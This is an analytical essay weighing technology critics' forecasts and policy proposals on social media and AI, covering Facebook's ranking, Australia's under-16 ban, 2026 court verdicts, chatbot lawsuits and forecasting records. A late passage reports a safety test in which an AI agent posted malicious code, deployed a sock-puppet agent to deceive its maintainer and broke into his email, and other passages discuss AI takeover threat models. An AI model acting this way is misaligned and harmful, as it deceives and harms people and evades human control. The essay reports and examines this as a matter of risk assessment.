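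The critics did much worse at predicting AI's effects on society, though they were supposed to specialize in this. Verification did not collapse in 2023, computing power has not replaced voters in deciding elections, and impostor scams grew more slowly than fraud as a whole. A company can create a capability by itself, but its social effects also depend on whether people want to use it, whether an easier method already works, and how others respond. In 2024, for example, people spreading political lies could mislabel old videos instead of making fakes, and Harris's friend's mother could call someone to check.

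Warnings can also help prevent the harm they describe. Twenty technology companies agreed in February 2024 to work against deceptive AI in that year's elections, and warnings like Harris and Raskin's may have encouraged them. The agreement probably explains only a small part of the result, because it could not have stopped anyone from using the cheap methods that Kapoor and Narayanan described.

The talk offered much better evidence for its claims about capabilities than for its forecast of the last human election, which it supported only with a scenario. For the capability claims, Harris and Raskin played a cloned voice, showed a working exploit and put up a chart of test scores.

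## How the critics' policy proposals fared

It makes sense to judge the critics' proposals by what happened when somebody tried them, because a critic can be right about a harm and still propose a remedy that does nothing. Conversely, a minimum age for social media might help children sleep even if feeds had little to do with the rise in teenage depression. Companies have redesigned products voluntarily, legislatures have passed design rules and age limits, and in 2026 juries made platforms pay damages.

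### Facebook's version of "time well spent"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its ranking to favor "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that people benefit more from using social media to connect with those they care about than from passively reading or watching. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. This was close to what Harris had been asking companies to do, which was to choose a human value even if people spent less time on their products. Facebook also had a commercial motive. Internal documents later showed that people had been posting and commenting less, and that staff feared they would eventually leave.

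Software can't measure how meaningful an interaction is, so engineers counted comments, replies and reshares. They gave these far more weight than a like, and more still when they were between friends and family. But a furious argument produces at least as many comments as a friendly conversation, so the formula rewarded both.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the *Wall Street Journal* a large collection of the company's internal documents. They showed that Facebook's own researchers had found misinformation, abuse and violent content to be unusually common among reshared posts. One Polish political party told the company that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Staff proposed to stop boosting posts that were predicted to be reshared in long chains, and Facebook did so for political and health posts in 2020. Facebook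 had adopted meaningful social interactions in place of an earlier proxy objective, and it protected the new objective in the same way. According to an internal message, Zuckerberg would not extend the fix if it greatly reduced those interactions.

Facebook replied, correctly, that Americans had been growing more divided for decades before 2018. The experiments of 2020 also did not find that its ranking made users more hostile. But the change was meant to improve people's time on Facebook, and the company never published good evidence that it did. This episode counts against letting a platform choose its own measure of well-being in private. It is weaker evidence against ranking by something other than engagement, because comments and reshares are also forms of engagement.

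The screen-time tools of the same period achieved little on their own. Apple, Google, Facebook and Instagram all added usage reports and optional limits in 2018. In 2023 TikTok gave every user under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which teenagers could bypass by entering a passcode. Average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes before the tool to 107 after it, according to internal documents that Kentucky's lawyers quoted in a lawsuit. The documents also show that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust in the company.

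Two tools worked better: the six-second wait in the Danish trial and the optional limits in the 2020 experiment both cut use. But the participants were volunteers, and the researchers who ran the trials had nothing to lose from lower use. The evidence supports adding friction, but gives little reason to trust a platform to add enough of it.

### Fiduciary duties and design codes

Harris told senators in 2019 that the law should treat platforms as fiduciaries, which must put a client's interests before their own, as lawyers must. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, had been developing the idea for several years. Senator Brian Schatz had introduced a bill based on it in December 2018, but Congress never passed it, so nobody knows how it would have worked.

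Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection in 2019. A doctor can usually earn a living while serving patients faithfully, but a company that sells its users' attention has a conflict of interest built into its business. Courts would either read the duty narrowly and change little, or read it strictly and forbid the business model. Harris might welcome a ban, but a legislature that wants one could restrict the business model directly. The Kids Online Safety Act proposed a less demanding duty, to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but it died in the House without a vote.

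Britain went further with its Age Appropriate Design Code, which regulators began to enforce in September 2021. Services that children are likely to use must use high privacy settings by default and must not nudge children into weakening them. Shortly before the deadline, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening, and Instagram made new accounts for younger teenagers private. Steve Wood, a former deputy at the regulator responsible for the code, later counted 128 changes for children's safety and privacy by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024, peaking in 2021. His count includes changes made for other reasons and doesn't measure whether children were better off. Still, regulators got companies to change several features Harris had complained about, which he had failed to do from inside Google.

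California passed a law modeled on the code in 2022. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued on First Amendment grounds, and a federal judge blocked the law in 2023. In 2024 an appeals court kept the block on a requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, because the requirement would have made companies judge speech on the state's behalf. The appeals court told the lower court to reconsider the rest, and in March 2025 the judge blocked the whole law again.

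A narrower California law of 2024 has done better. It stops platforms from giving minors a feed personalized from their past behavior unless a parent agrees, so it directly targets engagement ranking. The appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025 but blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes. Experience in Britain gives design codes some support, but an American version has to avoid telling companies which content is harmful.

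### Australia's under-16 rule

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. By mid-December, companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Many of these were probably duplic ​ate or abandoned, since Australia has about two million people aged 10 to 15 and only about half of them had an account.

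Australia's online safety regulator is running a survey with Stanford University, which gives a better measure. The table combines figures from the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), its accompanying recorded briefing, and Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

| Children aged 10 to 15 and their parents | Before the rule | Three months after |
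|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used social media every day | 61% | 58% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

Most of the children who kept their accounts didn't need a workaround. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said the platform had guessed their age wrongly.

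*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study that followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, suggests the same. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover. The difference between the last two groups might be a small effect of the law, but the study has too few participants to establish that.

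Most children in the regulator's survey reported little or no change in their well-being. This is almost no evidence about whether social media harms them. Even if losing an account improved a child's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, a fall of 10 percentage points in account-holding would raise the average by only 0.02, too little to detect in a survey of about 1,000 children.

Defenders of age limits argue that children miss social media less when their friends lose it too. After the rule began, the share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. Both shifts are modest but consistent with this argument, and they came before much change in behavior.

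As side effects of the ban, children played online games and used messaging apps more often, and some may now hide what they do, given the fall in parents' awareness. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in children's use of chatbots.

Amrit Kaur Purba writes that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one" in a commentary on the study of 408 adolescents, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*. Australia is now trying to enforce its ban. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Social media ban* that the maximum fine is 49.5 million Australian dollars, which the government plans to double, and that in October the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. The law is also being challenged in court. Associated Press'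 *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026) reports that the country's highest court heard the case in early November and that the government argued the rule was necessary to protect developing brains.

So far, Australia's experience counts against an age limit without working age checks. It doesn't show whether a limit that platforms actually apply would work, because nobody has seen one yet.

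School phone bans are easier to enforce, and researchers have more results on them. In 2025 Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 30 English secondary schools and found no difference in well-being between pupils at schools with strict phone policies and those at schools with permissive ones. Pupils at strict schools used their phones less during lessons and breaks, but not over the whole week. In a randomized trial with nearly 17,000 students at Indian colleges, Alp Sungu and colleagues found that collecting phones before class raised grades by about 0.09 standard deviations and left well-being unchanged. Schools have a reasonable case for using bans to improve learning, but there is little evidence that bans treat depression.

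### The verdicts of March 2026

On March 24, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram and exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury also found against Meta and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

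The Los Angeles case mattered more for the critics because it concerned design. Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The woman's lawyers therefore blamed features the companies had built, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations. They argued that the companies could have foreseen the danger, had safer options and didn't warn anyone, much as lawyers argue when they sue a carmaker over a badly placed fuel tank. Harris had been calling the same features hazards for years.

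In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, challenging the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young people without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube appealed a few days later.

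The New Mexico case went further. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that he called Meta's platforms a "significant contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis but declined to make the company change its algorithms because of Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta said it would appeal.

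Such findings are weak evidence that social media raised depression among teenagers in general, and a verdict for Meta would have been equally weak evidence that Instagram is safe. A civil jury in California decides whether the company's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in harming one person, and nine of the twelve jurors have to agree. Suppose heavy use doubles the risk of depression, from 10% to 20%. Of every 20 heavy users with depression, 10 would have had it anyway, so the chance that the platform made the difference for any one of them is 50%, just short of "more likely than not". The jurors therefore have to rely on the plaintiff's own history, which they may judge well or badly.

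Lawsuits can produce evidence that is useful to researchers whichever side wins, because lawyers can force a company to hand over documents. Litigation exposed Project Mercury, Meta's experiment on quitting Facebook.

Mike Masnick sets out the free-speech objection in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He asks readers to imagine Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, but showing only videos of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted, he argues, so the harm must come from the content, which Section 230 protects. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who finds the line between design choices and decisions about publishing other people's content "illusory". If they are right, anyone could sue a small forum over how it sorts its posts.

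The thought experiment shows that a feed needs interesting content to hold people, but it doesn't show that design adds nothing. In the Netflix experiment, viewers watched less with autoplay off, even though they had the same programs to choose from. The objection is much stronger for recommendations, because choosing which posts to show is close to what an editor does. The New Mexico judge set roughly the same limit when he ordered payment but no changes to the algorithms.

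Harris argues that liability changes companies' incentives, but that depends on the size of the penalties. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, so the $6 million Los Angeles award is roughly a quarter of an hour's revenue. But that trial was a test for thousands of similar claims, and a thousand such awards would cost $6 billion. The largest penalty so far came from a separate New Mexico lawsuit that was not about addictive design. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that in October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, after jurors had counted 43,899,720 violations.

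Experience supports using liability to compensate people and uncover documents. The appeals are undecided, so nobody can yet say whether liability makes products safer.

### From feeds to chatbots in court

Lawyers used the same theory in lawsuits over chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his dependence on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him dangerous help, and that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety testing to beat a rival. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

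The Center for Humane Technology gave the families' lawyers technical advice in both cases. That explains why the complaints are so similar to the critics' talks, with the same emphasis on companies racing to release products that imitate intimacy. It also means the lawsuits aren't independent support for the Center's views.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed. The judge declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage and allowed claims that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so the defective-product theory never reached a jury or an appeals court.

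Liability fits chatbots better than feeds in that Section 230 is a much weaker defense for a chatbot's company. That company supplies both the design and the words, while other people write the harmful posts that Instagram shows. The conversation logs also show exactly what the chatbot told the user, but establishing what would have happened without it is as hard as in the social media cases.

Legislators have acted faster on companion chatbots than they did on social media feeds. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the chatbot is not human. California's law also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. Governor Gavin Newsom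 vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, saying it might in effect ban them from using such products at all.

Experience with social media suggests that the break reminders will have little effect. TikTok's limit, which began after one hour rather than three, cut use by only a minute and a half. Rules for "known" minors also seem likely to miss many children, since half of the Australian children who kept their accounts said no platform had asked them to confirm their age. The evidence on social media feeds covers nothing closely similar to the suicide procedures, so those need their own tests.

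### The AI Roadmap

The Center for Humane Technology bases its current program, the AI Roadmap, on seven principles. Experience with social media provides much more evidence about some of them than about others.

| Principle | Closest experience with social media | Bearing on the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should test AI and show that it is safe before release | Meta stopped Project Mercury after unwelcome results | Supports outside access to test results, with less to say about tests before release |
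| Companies should owe the public a duty of care and be liable for harm | The 2026 verdicts and orders | Supports it for compensation, with no evidence yet of safer products |
| AI should serve well-being and not mimic humans | Trials of autoplay and of a wait before apps open | Supports attention to design, but does not bear on mimicry |
| AI should not automate away meaningful work | None | Does not bear on it |
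| Companies should not harvest people's data, attention and behavior | Cambridge Analytica and the $25 billion order | Supports it |
| Countries should agree on limits | None | Does not bear on it |
| Power over AI should be spread across society | A few companies set the rules for billions of users | Supports the worry, but not any particular remedy |

The principle on testing would put the burden of proof on the builder, as drug regulators do. A trial before release could catch common problems. The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, for example, was long enough to pick up signs of dependency. But if a product seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial of that size, with about 2,000 people, would have only a 2% chance of including anyone it would harm. Companies would still have to watch for harm after release and let outsiders see what they found.

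Evidence for the ban on mimicking humans has to come from research on chatbots. That research partly supports the ban, since warmth did increase attachment, but a complete ban would also remove the warmth that comforts some lonely people. A rule against particular tactics, such as making users feel guilty when they say goodbye, would have better evidence behind it and take away less of that comfort.

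The biggest gap in this record is international limits. No group of countries ever agreed on a limit for feeds, and they had less need for one than they do for AI. Australia can protect its own children without waiting for other countries, and Britain, France, Spain and others can choose whether to copy its rule. But restricting its own AI developers doesn't protect a country from a dangerous model built abroad. The useful precedents are treaties on nuclear testing or chemical weapons, where governments had to work out how to detect cheating before they could rely on one another's promises.

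## How much a record on social media says about AI

A critic's record matters most when people can't check the claim itself. Anyone who doubts that autoplay keeps people watching can read the Netflix experiment, regardless of who first complained about autoplay. But nobody can look up whether AI will escape human control, so listeners judge the speaker instead. Harris encourages this when he says that everything he predicted about social media happened.

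### Six hits or four

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much a critic's record should change a listener's beliefs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a discerning critic gets 70% of specific claims right, while an indiscriminate alarmist, who warns about everything, gets 40% right. The listener doesn't know which kind of critic is speaking and considers the two equally likely at first.

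Each hit multiplies the odds that the critic is discerning by 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75, and each miss multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. Six hits and two misses therefore multiply the odds by 1.75⁶ × 0.5², or about 7.2.

| Record | Odds | Chance that the critic is discerning | Chance that the next claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Even | 50% | 55% |
| 6 hits, 2 misses | 7.2 to 1 for discerning | 88% | 66% |
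| 4 hits, 4 misses | 1.7 to 1 for alarmist | 37% | 51% |
| 4 hits, 2 misses | 2.3 to 1 for discerning | 70% | 61% |

The second and third records could belong to the same person. If two of the eight claims are vague, a generous scorer will call them hits and a strict one will call them misses, and that difference alone reverses the conclusion. Leaving vague claims out, as in the last row, is usually better.

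Even a complete reversal changes the chance that the next claim is right by only 15 percentage points. A good record is a reason to listen to someone, but it is far from enough to show whether a particular forecast is true.

### Who keeps the score

People scoring the same predictions can reach very different results. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu scored the list Diamandis had cited at 7%. The highest score among the well-known futurists Luu could assess was 10%. Luu found that many of them made vague predictions and claimed credit for anything similar, and that almost all counted their hits and ignored their misses.

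Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, judged futurists' record more favorably the same year. For Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, the firm Arb Research scored predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. Isaac Asimov was right 44% of the time, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. These rates exclude ambiguous predictions and near misses. Counting all of those as wrong would lower Asimov's rate to 35%.

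Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss, and that Arb gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen. He accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly "rounding up" in favor of a conclusion Karnofsky already held, that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to this criticism, would judge forecasting records "pretty differently" from Luu.

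Harris and Raskin expected AI to reach expert level in competition mathematics during 2023, and it did so in September 2024. Their forecast would be a miss under Luu's rules and essentially correct under Diamandis's. Luu is right that a dated forecast should be judged on its date, but anyone deciding in 2023 how seriously to take AI would have done better to believe this forecast than to dismiss it.

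A hit rate also means little without some idea of how hard the predictions were. Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark for a good hit rate. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a prediction with no trend behind it. Heinlein got only one of 17 hard predictions right. Judged by difficulty, Harris and Raskin deserve little credit for warning that companies would offer chatbots to children, since Snapchat already did. They deserve a good deal of credit for saying that machines would out-persuade people.

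### Shared premises, averted harms and lucky critics

The arithmetic treats each claim as a separate test, but critics often derive many claims from one premise. Forecasts of cloned voices, automated hacking and expert mathematics all follow from the premise that models would keep improving quickly. If three of the six hits in the example depend on a premise like that, they count as one hit, and the odds drop from 7.2:1 to 2.3:1. Misses can also share a premise, as with several failed forecasts about society that assumed people would have no good defenses.

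A successful warning can also look like a mistake, because the harm it prevents never appears. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that warnings prevent a third of the harms critics correctly foresee. The discerning critic's visible hit rate falls from 70% to 47%, and the alarmist's from 40% to 27%. A miss is then much weaker evidence that a critic is an alarmist. The discerning critic becomes 2.6 times as likely as the alarmist to score four hits in eight, whereas without prevention the alarmist was more likely to do so.

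Critics could explain away any failed prediction by saying that people acted to prevent the harm, so this defense needs evidence that somebody acted and that the action was large enough to matter. There is fairly good evidence of this for YouTube's changes in 2019. It is harder to name anything that kept voice and document checks from failing in 2023. Some forecasters rule out this defense in advance. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs". Luu recounts that when they didn't, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and later denied having made predictions at all.

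Karnofsky also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's advice not to judge past thinkers by the ones who became famous for being right. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who warn about technology, 100 are discerning, 900 are alarmists, and each makes eight claims. About 55 of the discerning critics and 45 of the alarmists will get at least six right. A journalist who interviews only people with records that good will therefore be talking to a lucky alarmist almost half the time.

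The best way to correct for selection bias is to check what critics predicted after they became well known. Luu did this with Steve Yegge, a programmer who got about half of his 2004 predictions right and continued to do well after Luu noticed him. Harris was already famous by 2023, so the forecasts in "The AI Dilemma" are a fairer test of his judgment than the warnings that made him famous.

### Technology is easier to predict than society

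Those forecasts did better on what AI would be able to do than on what it would do to society. The science fiction writers show the same pattern. Subtracting Arb's count of predictions about technology from its overall count leaves the predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture:

| | Right about the technology | Right about its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
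| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

The numbers are small for two of the three, and the predictions may have differed in difficulty. Still, the gap suggests that Harris and Raskin's weakness is a common one, and that their success in predicting hacking is weak evidence that they are right about democracy. Some of the credit for their technical forecasts also belongs to the people they interviewed. Knowing whom to believe is a skill, but a different one from understanding how a feed affects its users.

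The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert prediction, collecting forecasts about politics and economics from 284 specialists over two decades. Their accuracy fell toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and famous experts tended to be less accurate than obscure ones. Luu studied different people and questions, and also found that "big idea" forecasters did badly and that those with deep knowledge of their subject did better.

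Harris knows product design from the inside, and his claims about it have held up best. But he also attributes long lists of harms to a single race, first for attention and now to build AI. Tetlock's findings are a reason to be wary of such claims even when the big idea behind them is sound, because no one can predict from the idea alone how large an effect will be or when it will arrive.

Pessimists are not necessarily better forecasters. Luu took a quick, informal look at well-known ones, including Harris's fellow critic Jaron Lanier, and found them no more accurate than the optimists.

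People who build AI have the same difficulty outside their own subject. In Narayanan and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation between two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan says that AI researchers who predict the end of a profession often have a very narrow understanding of what the job involves. His example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. Hinton now accepts that he was wrong about the timing by a factor of about three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

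### The case that the record hardly matters

Many people who worry about AI would say all this is irrelevant because they never relied on Harris. The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings. He used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would run the world and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the American military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

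In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone nearer to 10% than 1%. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. He worries that thieves could steal such a system before its developers had made it safe, and that companies might not notice in time that something was going wrong. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants laboratories to stop work on better algorithms "right now".

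Harris's evidence comes from AI systems. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) retells his example of a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete a task. When the code's human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. It also broke into the maintainer's email. This behavior is equally alarming whether or not Harris's claims about YouTube were true.

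So the independence argument is right about takeover. It doesn't prove that Christiano's probabilities are right, since no test produces a figure of 10%. His record can't settle the matter soon either. If the year passes without a takeover, the odds that he is a better forecaster than someone who put the year's risk at 1% fall by only about 9% (0.90 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.91). The three-year 50% estimate is easier to test, since three years without a takeover would roughly halve the odds, but it applies only if nobody slows development.

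Expert opinion on AI risk is also subject to a selection effect. Narayanan points out that people who go into AI often already believe it will change the world, for better or worse, and are therefore more likely to worry about existential risk. He adds that this doesn't make them wrong. Harris learned much of what he knows about advanced AI from people in the field, so his agreement with people like Christiano adds little evidence beyond their own views.

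### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and deciding to adopt them, and argue that each happens at its own speed. On this view, even very capable models will take decades to transform the economy, because organizations and laws change slowly.

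If they are right, social media is a more useful precedent for AI, and the experience of people who studied it closely is more useful too. But that precedent also makes the critics' most extreme forecasts less likely, because people kept control of social media. Harris treats AI as similar to social media when he cites his record, but as unlike anything before it when he warns of a superintelligent "god". He can consistently believe that the incentives are the same and the machines far more powerful, but his record supports only the claim about incentives.

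Events since 2025 fit the argument about slow adoption quite well. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, when the communities behind Lean certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. But *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that gradual early effects do not imply that AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

Supporters of both views have since accepted much of this point. Kapoor (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with people who had published a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. They agreed that AI would mostly behave like a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence arrived, if it ever did. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence for either side.

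Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The disagreement with Christiano is easier to test on this point. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. The results should be much more useful for judging who is right than another review of the evidence about YouTube.

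The choice of view affects policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and attacks. In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and his co-authors add that some of the industry's strongest critics assume, as many AI chief executives do, that superintelligence would overcome every social obstacle. This is close to the charge of criti-hype, except that Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI to keep improving quickly.

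Their objection doesn't apply to everything the critics propose. Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review one another's work, notes that it doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. It also shouldn't apply to rules on companion chatbots, because those rules don't depend on a forecast of superintelligence.

### Sudden takeover and slow collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who also co-wrote the 2021 study of a recommender that learned to make simulated users more partisan, offers a way to sort the critics' claims about AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls a risk "decisive" if it involves an abrupt event, typically caused by one superintelligent system whose effects spread everywhere. An "accumulative" risk builds up through many smaller disruptions from different AI systems. These disruptions weaken institutions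 and make one another worse, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe official information, and governments too busy at home to cooperate drift into war.

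Harris made an accumulative argument in 2019, when he told senators that technology was destroying society's ability to deal with its other problems. Evidence about social media can therefore test parts of such a story, but not all of it:

| Claim about AI | Type of risk | What social media can add |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will exploit people's attachment to chatbots | Accumulative | A good deal about incentives and design, less about the size of the harm |
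| AI will destroy the trust a society needs to respond to a crisis | Accumulative | Some evidence on whether feeds did this, most of it showing small or undetectable effects |
| Competition will push companies to release unsafe systems | Either | Examples of the pressure, and of companies that resisted it for a while |
| Mass unemployment will destabilize countries | Accumulative | Almost nothing |
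| A superintelligent system will escape control | Decisive | Almost nothing |

The evidence on trust is a reason to be more doubtful of the accumulative story, but not to dismiss it. The experiments on feeds mostly lasted weeks or months, while Kasirzadeh describes damage that builds up over many years. Chatbots have also shifted opinions more in a single conversation than most feed experiments did in weeks.

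Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic does show how fast a shock can travel, but it is a poor example of an irreversible collapse, because most economies recovered within a few years. She needs evidence that the damage would last, and social media can't provide it, because countries can still pass laws against its harms.

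The two types also need different safeguards. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many regulators to watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do for risks that could spread between banks. Experience with social media platforms helps with the second task because it shows how much outsiders miss when companies keep their data private.

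The social media record is much less useful for judging whether AI systems would resist correction. When Facebook cut the weight on reshares, its ranking software didn't copy itself elsewhere or deceive the engineers. The company had been slow to act because it wanted the engagement. Tests like the UK institute's are better suited to finding out whether an AI system would resist people who really want to correct it.
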